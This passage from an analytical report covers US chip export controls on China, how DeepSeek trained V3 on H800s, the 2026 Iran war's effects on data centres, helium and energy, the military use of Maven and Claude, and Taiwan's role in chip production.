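Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay under the second limit. They calculated as fast as the A100 and H100, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
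| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

In October 2023 BIS replaced these criteria with a rule that dropped link speed and added "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below the threshold. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

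The H20 falls just below these limits, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It has only 15% of the H100's computing power but more memory, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the April 2025 restriction, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Chinese buyers therefore paid around $80,000 for as much computing power as one H100, which cost American buyers about $30,000, though the H20's extra memory was worth part of the difference.

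In December 2024 the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes. The following month it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

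### Permission from Washington, resistance from Beijing

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In August 2025 the administration approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. A January 2026 rule came with a 25% charge and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites an estimate of 900,000.

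By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It had raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China. Its market regulator had also accused Nvidia of breaking the 2020 antitrust terms. In July 2026 a senior American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, but each had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

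Licence records from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved about a quarter of them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 of the approved chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that would be some 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. The sales equalled about 2% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue.

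China has used export controls of its own, restricting gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. In July 2025 the United States dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets. This leverage may not last. Akimitsu finds that China's dominance comes from refining capacity rather than geology. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so other countries could produce it if they built the plants.

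A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened Washington's controls again. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal. The rule requires exporters to obtain a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined performance score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is headquartered in the United States.

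This could affect the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep abroad. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and Washington wants to limit their computing power, but both policies leave those companies with fewer Nvidia chips.

### How DeepSeek trained a model on slower links

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou funded by a hedge fund, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. On its release in December 2024, V3 performed about as well as the leading American models, apart from those built for long reasoning. The V3 technical report describes how the company reduced both computation and the overhead of moving data between chips.

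The largest saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, or experts, and the model chooses 8 of them for each token, along with one that every token uses. The calculation needed to train a model is roughly:

6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

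Training DeepSeek's V3 took an estimated 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported 30.8 million hours of H100 time, 11 times the 2.8 million hours of H800 time that DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles the speed and halves the memory those numbers need. Shorter numbers are less precise, so the engineers scaled them in small blocks to keep one extreme value from distorting all the others, and added up the results at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

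A mixture of experts creates a communication problem. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer across 64 chips in eight servers, so every token had to travel to its experts and back. Data moved at about 160 gigabytes a second within a server but only 50 between servers. A token with experts in eight different servers would cross the slower network up to eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers. It sent each of these servers one copy of the token, which the server passed to the right chips over its faster internal links.

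Even so, communication took about as long as calculation. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that processed two batches of data at once, calculating one while the other was in transit. If calculation and communication each take one second, overlapping them cuts the time per batch from two seconds to nearly one. The company also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, and avoided splitting individual layers across the chips in a server, a common technique that needs the fast links the H800 lacked.

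The export controls explain only some of these choices. Google had published large mixture-of-experts models before 2022, and using fewer parameters or shorter numbers saves money on any chip. The careful handling of links inside the server is more clearly a response to the H800, because researchers with H100s would have had less reason to spend months on it.

V3's reported cost of $5.6 million drew attention in January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would have been around $60 million for 2,048 H800s at $30,000 each. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation.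 The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final training run, but a rival starting from nothing would have needed far more.

DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the 2022 rule allowed. Some people took the model as proof that the controls had failed, but it is better evidence that the rule's limit was badly chosen. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

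### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had been falling. Including smuggled chips, the share was probably about 8%. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total.

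Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases dominate the total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Neither set of allegations has been fully proven. Epoch AI then adjusted for false reports, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. For the second method, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell.

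| Method | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Trade statistics offer another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

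Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. But its best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for the year is therefore equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks it will get the memory for its 2026 chips.

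| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips thus depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy legally. The warning before the December 2024 controls gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of memory to China that month. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the shipment was enough for 875,000 of them, more than all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025, though other Chinese companies presumably bought some of the stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around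 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

In August 2023 Nvidia said that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had kept buying that share, they might now own a fifth or more of the world's AI computing power instead of about 8%. But their share would probably have fallen anyway, because American hyperscalers increased their spending quickly. It seems likely that the controls cut China's computing power by about half, not counting what it rents abroad.

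### American suppliers and research ties

American companies also lost customers because of the controls. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, examines American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% relative to the market soon after the announcements, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Many stopped selling even to Chinese customers that were not on any export control list, but the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

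Supporters of the controls can cite a CSIS study from the same year, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, which found no such harm at leading chip companies in the short term. Both findings can be true, because a company can lose sales and still protect its research budget, especially if it expects new markets. The CSIS study covers a period when ChatGPT was creating enormous demand for chips, which would have hidden a moderate loss of Chinese revenue. It cannot rule out damage to research that takes five or ten years to produce a product, or to smaller suppliers that gained little from the boom.

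Scientific ties between the United States and China weakened before the 2022 controls. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared the careers of ethnically Chinese graduate students with those of other students. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who attended became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Chinese scientists also cited American work much less, while Americans cited Chinese work as often as before.

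The number of papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers fell in 2021 for the first time in decades, according to a 2022 analysis in *Nature*. The AI Index found that the number of joint AI papers still grew that year, but by only 2.1%, the slowest rate since at least 2010.

Chip controls cannot have caused changes that came before them. More likely causes are visa restrictions, the pandemic and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that investigated scientists with Chinese connections from 2018 to 2022. The later controls may have made matters worse, but their effect would be hard to separate from that of the general hostility between the two governments.

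### Export law reaches AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the result as licensing in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

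The order targeted AI itself, so it was not an outside shock, but it shows how a legal tool developed for one purpose can be used for another. By 2026 the department had years of experience restricting AI hardware, and it could act against a model without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. Developers have little way of knowing when it might do so again. The AI Diffusion Rule had created an export category for the parameters of certain advanced models, but BIS deleted that category in November 2026 along with most of the rule.

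China is also extending its controls from materials to AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts access through websites and apps, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models online. The American rule of November, by contrast, treats large-scale remote use of chips much like a shipment. The exemptions suit China's strategy of winning users with freely downloadable models.

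### A longer lead or a stronger rival

Supporters of the controls argue that they have preserved an American lead in computing power, the resource that matters most for advanced AI. McGuire (2025), who worked on export policy at the White House, told Congress that the controls were among America's most powerful tools in its technological competition with China. Much of their effect comes from restrictions on chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that without ASML's most advanced machines, China should be unable to make two- and three-nanometre chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese chips have unreliable and poorly documented software, so developers still prefer Western ones for training.

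Opponents reply that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from one another. An analysis published by The Republic of Agora (2024) predicts that China will "design out" American technology by replacing it with Chinese or other foreign products, and "design around" it by finding methods that do not need it. American companies would then lose the revenue that pays for their research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Critics also doubt that a lead in chips produces a lasting lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

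Both sides are partly right, because they are measuring different things. China's share of computing power is low, but its models are only months behind. Companies whose models get similar test scores can still differ greatly in how many people they can serve or how many experiments they can run, which depend more on computing power than test scores do.

China would have supported its own chipmakers to become more self-reliant even without the American controls. It announced in 2014 that it wanted a world-leading chip industry by 2030, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chips before the 2022 controls. China also came to dominate solar panels and batteries without an American embargo. The controls probably did change the behaviour of private buyers such as Tencent and Alibaba, which had little reason to accept worse chips while they could buy Nvidia's.

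The licence applications cover 3.4 million American chips, more than twice as many as Huawei can make in a year, which suggests that this change has not gone far. Companies would not have asked for so many if Chinese chips were good enough. The figure may overstate demand, as inflated orders did in the chip shortage. But demand still appears strong, since smuggled chips sell for up to twice their normal price.

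The price of smuggled chips and Huawei's future output would help to settle the argument. If smuggled chips fell towards their normal price while the controls were still being enforced, Chinese chips would have become a real substitute. Huawei's output matters most in 2027 and 2028, after its stock of foreign memory chips has run out. Output near 1% of Nvidia's would mean that the controls were still holding China back, while 10% or more, without large-scale smuggling, would suggest that they had helped to create the competitor they were meant to prevent.

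## The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, after talks on its nuclear programme had failed. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases. It also largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas. Within three days of the first strikes, Iranian drones had damaged Amazon data centres, and in March Qatar stopped producing helium, which chip factories need.

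The war has not ended, and its effects on AI are still unfolding. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but the US Navy started blockading Iranian ports five days later. The blockade ended on 18 June, when an interim agreement took effect (The Straits Times, *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain*, 2026). The agreement broke down in early July after Iran attacked ships in the strait, and the US reimposed the blockade on 15 July (Arab News, *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships*, 2026). By late November talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). On 4 December Iran said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable (CBS News, *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*). By then, American forces had guided more than 4,000 ships out of the Gulf.

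### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

News reports disagree about when Iran hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and whether it hit two or three. The confusion about the date comes partly from AWS, which reported on Sunday 1 March only that "objects" had struck a site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It took nearly 36 hours to confirm that they were drones, according to The Stack. The counts differ because drones directly struck two sites in the UAE, while another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026).

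AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another. A customer with copies in two zones can survive a fire or power cut in one, because such accidents seldom happen in two places at once. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail on one day in 10,000. But drones launched in the same attack can hit both zones, so the failures are related. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones, which defeated the usual backup plans.

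| Date | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | First zone down | Working |
| 2 March | Second zone loses power | One zone offline |
| April | Repairs expected to take several more months | Second zone disrupted, whole region offline |
| 15 September | One zone's data unrecoverable, work continuing on two | Region's data unrecoverable |

The drones damaged buildings and power supplies, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps lost service. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 AWS services were still disrupted in the UAE at the end of April. Some customers recovered much faster. The ride-hailing company Careem moved its services overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). AWS said in September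 that most customers had resumed work in other regions. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that customers who had kept data only in Bahrain or in the worst-hit UAE zone lost it permanently. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of such centres in the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military does use AWS, but Amazon runs its classified services from separate data centres in the United States, so the strikes probably did little to interrupt those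 services. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

Morales reports in *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai* that Iran also threatened Nvidia and Microsoft, and struck an Oracle data centre in early April. Kahn writes that the AWS attack was believed to be the first deliberate air strike on data centres in a war. That is doubtful, because Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre in 2022. But the AWS attack does seem to have been the first military action to disrupt a large American technology company's services.

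The direct loss of AI computing power was probably small. The services that failed were mostly ordinary ones such as storage and databases, and Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mainly on new infrastructure. The strikes had a greater effect on investors' view of the Gulf as a place to build.

### The Gulf's AI plans

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were planning 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, according to Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026). The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, involves OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle. Soliman cites a cost of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, which would put the three countries' plans at $240 billion to $500 billion. Most of this capacity was still only planned. The research firm DC Byte counted 2 gigawatts of data centres of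 all kinds under development in the Gulf in March, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that the war has not changed the Gulf's three main advantages of money, energy and location. The money comes from state funds that can wait decades for a return and see AI as a replacement for oil. Soliman thinks threats often make governments invest more in an industry, as Taiwan did in chips under decades of Chinese threats. The investment firm Brookfield confirmed that it would go ahead with a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's state fund.

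Taiwan is an imperfect comparison because China has threatened Taiwan's chip factories but never bombed them. Gulf governments can also stay committed to AI while building elsewhere. Semafor reports that G42, the UAE's leading AI company, already had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as at home. The American hyperscalers, whose shareholders are less patient than a state fund, had mostly said nothing about their plans when Soliman wrote in May.

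The argument about location depends on latency, the delay before a distant computer responds. Mumbai is about 2,000 kilometres from the Gulf and 13,000 from Virginia. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip from Mumbai takes at least 20 milliseconds to the Gulf and 130 to Virginia. On real networks, Soliman gives 25 to 40 milliseconds for the Gulf and 150 to 200 for Virginia. The difference matters in a voice conversation, but hardly at all when a long answer takes a minute or an AI agent's task takes an hour. The Gulf's advantage also depends on undersea cables, many of which pass through the Red Sea or the Strait of Hormuz.

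Energy is the stronger argument, since the Gulf has cheap gas and data centres elsewhere wait years for grid connections. Soliman concedes that Iranian attacks on power stations could undermine it.

Soliman also thinks air defences can protect the sites. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones had hit something. About 95% of the drones failed. But if each drone independently has a 5% chance of getting through, there is a 64% chance that at least one in a group of 20 will, and a 92% chance for a group of 50. One hit may be enough, because data centres rely on exposed cooling equipment. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the *Financial Times* that knocking out some of the chillers could take a site fully offline.

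Other analysts and investors were more worried than Soliman. Winter-Levy called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come". Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that building more in the Middle East might require missile defences for data centres. A private equity manager told Semafor that investors were showing more interest than expected in European sites, and Tech Newsday reported that Pure Data Centre Group had paused its planned investment in the region. But speakers at a forum in June said major companies would not abandon the Gulf (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*).

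By September both sides had some evidence for their views. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was continuing, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, said its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, which at Soliman's prices would pay for about 1% of that plan. A week later six people told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus because of the war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported that the country would build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one covering ten square miles.

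Soliman had recommended this dispersal, and in July again defended building in the region in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*. But each site needs its own power, cooling and guards, and training one large model across several sites is harder than training it in one place. So far the war seems to have made the Gulf's AI plans slower and more expensive without ending them. If those plans shrink, the world's total computing power need not fall much, because American and European data centres would readily buy the chips instead.

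### Helium

The war also threatened chip production far from the Gulf. Helium became the main worry, as neon had been after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Chipmakers carve circuits into a silicon wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas, inside a vacuum chamber. The plasma heats the wafer, and uneven heating spoils the pattern. A vacuum has no air to carry the heat away, so the machine passes a thin stream of helium between the wafer and the cooled plate beneath it.

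Chip factories have no good substitute for helium for cooling wafers. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and does not react with anything in the chamber. Hydrogen conducts heat even better but is flammable and reactive. Factories also use helium to find leaks, because its tiny atoms escape through gaps that would stop most other gases. They can use other gases for some jobs, such as flushing out equipment.

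Nearly all commercial helium comes from natural gas fields. Qatar cools its natural gas into a liquid for shipping. Helium stays a gas at that temperature, so Qatar can collect it from what remains. When Qatar stops liquefying natural gas, it also stops producing helium. This happened in March after Iranian strikes, removing roughly a third of the world's helium supply (CBS News' *It's not just oil*).

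Buyers could not just wait for the ships to return. Helium is shipped as a liquid at about −269°C, in insulated containers of around 40,000 litres. Heat leaks in and slowly boils the liquid, raising the pressure until the container has to release gas to avoid bursting, after roughly 35 to 48 days. A full container stuck behind the strait would eventually start to lose its cargo this way. The voyage from Qatar to South Korea takes about three weeks, which leaves only two to four weeks for delays. Storing helium for years requires an underground cavern, and few suitable ones exist.

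The price of helium rose, but what chipmakers paid is hard to know. Helium is not traded on a public exchange, and large users mostly buy it from industrial gas companies under private long-term contracts. In a shortage, these suppliers can add surcharges or ration deliveries. Buyers without contracts pay spot prices, which rise much faster. As with neon, running out was a greater danger to chipmakers than higher prices.

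In March some forecasters predicted that a lack of helium would force chip factories to shut down within weeks. South Korea seemed especially vulnerable because it bought most of its helium from Qatar and makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. No major chipmaker appears to have announced such a shutdown. Counterpoint estimated that DRAM shipments rose slightly over the year to the third quarter, which also suggests that the factories kept working. Helium may still have limited production a little, since manufacturers would have made more if they could during the AI-driven memory shortage.

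The forecasts were wrong partly because losing a third of the world's helium does not mean chipmakers lose a third of theirs. Chipmakers use perhaps a quarter of the world's normal supply, and about two thirds of that supply remains without Qatar. They can outbid most other buyers, such as welders and balloon sellers, though hospitals also need helium to cool MRI scanners.

Recycling helium reduces how much factories have to buy. A factory that uses 100 units a month and recovers half needs to buy only 50. If its suppliers then cut deliveries by a third, it is about 17 units short, instead of 33 without recycling. Factories could cover some of the remaining gap by drawing on stocks, saving helium for the jobs that require it, or buying from other producers. The United States produces more helium than Qatar, Algeria also exports it, and China can buy from Russia. Gas companies still needed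 time to redirect containers across the world, so stocks were most useful in the first weeks.

These defences work better against a short interruption than a long one. Morales warned in the spring that damaged plants could take months or years to return to pre-war output. Even so, the chip industry has so far handled the loss of Qatar's helium much as it handled the loss of Ukraine's neon.

### Gas and electricity

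Taiwan faced a more immediate danger from the loss of natural gas. It generates nearly half its electricity from gas, almost all of it imported, and before the war about a third of those imports came from Qatar. Qatari gas therefore supplied about a sixth of Taiwan's electricity. Taiwanese law requires importers to keep only 11 days' worth of gas in storage, so they had to find other cargoes quickly, competing with Japan, South Korea and Europe.

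TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. If power ran short, the government would probably cut other users first, and it could burn more coal. Nvidia's record sales later in the year suggest that TSMC had the power it needed. Taiwan could still buy gas from Australia and the United States, but a blockade of the island would cut off every supplier.

Higher energy prices had less effect on AI than on most heavy users of electricity. Oil passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126, but data centres use little oil except in backup generators. In the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, power stations burn American gas. The country's export terminals were already busy, so foreign buyers could not quickly import much more of that gas and push up its price.

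Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre by only roughly 5% to 9%. Running all year, the site would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $530 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. If it cost $30 billion to $50 billion to build and equip, spreading that over five years comes to $6 billion to $10 billion a year.

Expensive energy can also affect AI by raising inflation and interest rates, as it did in 2022. Investors showed little sign of pulling back in 2026, and Anthropic reached its valuation of nearly $1 trillion while the strait was still largely closed. By mid-October, Middle Eastern oil exports had passed their pre-war level because producers were using other routes as well as Hormuz, where traffic was at about 82% of normal. If the war slows AI spending through interest rates, the effect may take another year or two to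 appear.

### Maven, Claude and the Pentagon

American forces also used AI to help select targets in the war. Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google employees protested against in 2018, grew into a targeting system that the software company Palantir now supplies. It combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence, marks possible targets on a map and helps officers match them with weapons. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

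That is one target every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work equally, each would have less than half an hour per target, though planners had probably studied many of the sites for years. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

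Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Several news organisations cited by Kahn reported that the military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

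Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the war began. In July 2025 it had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms forbade the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, arguing that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic refused to drop either restriction. It argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

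On 27 February, the day before the bombing started, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The order gave the military six months to replace Claude, which is why it could still be in use the next day. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. The dispute began before the war, so the war cannot have caused it, but the war did make the outcome more important.

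Anthropic's two restrictions would not have prevented the reported use of Claude in Iran, because the company allowed Claude to help identify foreign military targets as long as a person made the decision. Before the war, much of the public argument was about weapons that choose their own targets. Maven raised a different problem, since officers can formally approve every strike and still have too little time to check what the software shows them. A rule requiring human approval does little about this unless it also sets standards for the time and evidence the person needs.

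The attacks on AWS also raised concern about data centres that serve both civilian and military customers. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Soliman describes a data centre that runs military systems as neither purely civilian nor clearly military. A bank or hospital using the same servers may not know that military systems run on them. Cloud companies could reduce the danger by keeping military work in separate buildings, but an enemy might not believe they had done so, or might attack the civilian sites anyway for their economic value.

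The war has not produced binding international rules on military AI. Supporters can cite the speed of the American campaign as evidence for what they already believed, and critics can cite the school in Minab. The school is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because human planners working without Maven could have made the same mistake if an old database still listed the building as military. But with fewer targets a day, they would have had more time to notice the children.

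## A war over Taiwan, which has not happened

The Iran war threatened supplies that chip factories need, but a war over Taiwan could stop the factories themselves. AI forecasters therefore discuss it more than any other outside shock. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people. China regards it as Chinese territory and has never ruled out taking it by force.

### What other countries could make

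Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production at 92%, citing a 2021 study that predates TSMC's production in Arizona. The share has probably not fallen far. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) says TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced AI chips, though that figure includes its Arizona output. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants run, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Taiwanese companies also make much of the equipment around the chips. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

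If Taiwan stopped producing chips, packaging might be a bigger problem than logic, because the largest AI chip designers use little of the world's advanced logic but nearly all of its advanced packaging. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, if plants outside Taiwan make 8% of advanced logic and gave all of it to AI, they could cover about two-thirds of what those designers used in 2025. Packaging companies other than TSMC have about a tenth of the market and could cover at most a ninth of the designers' needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work).

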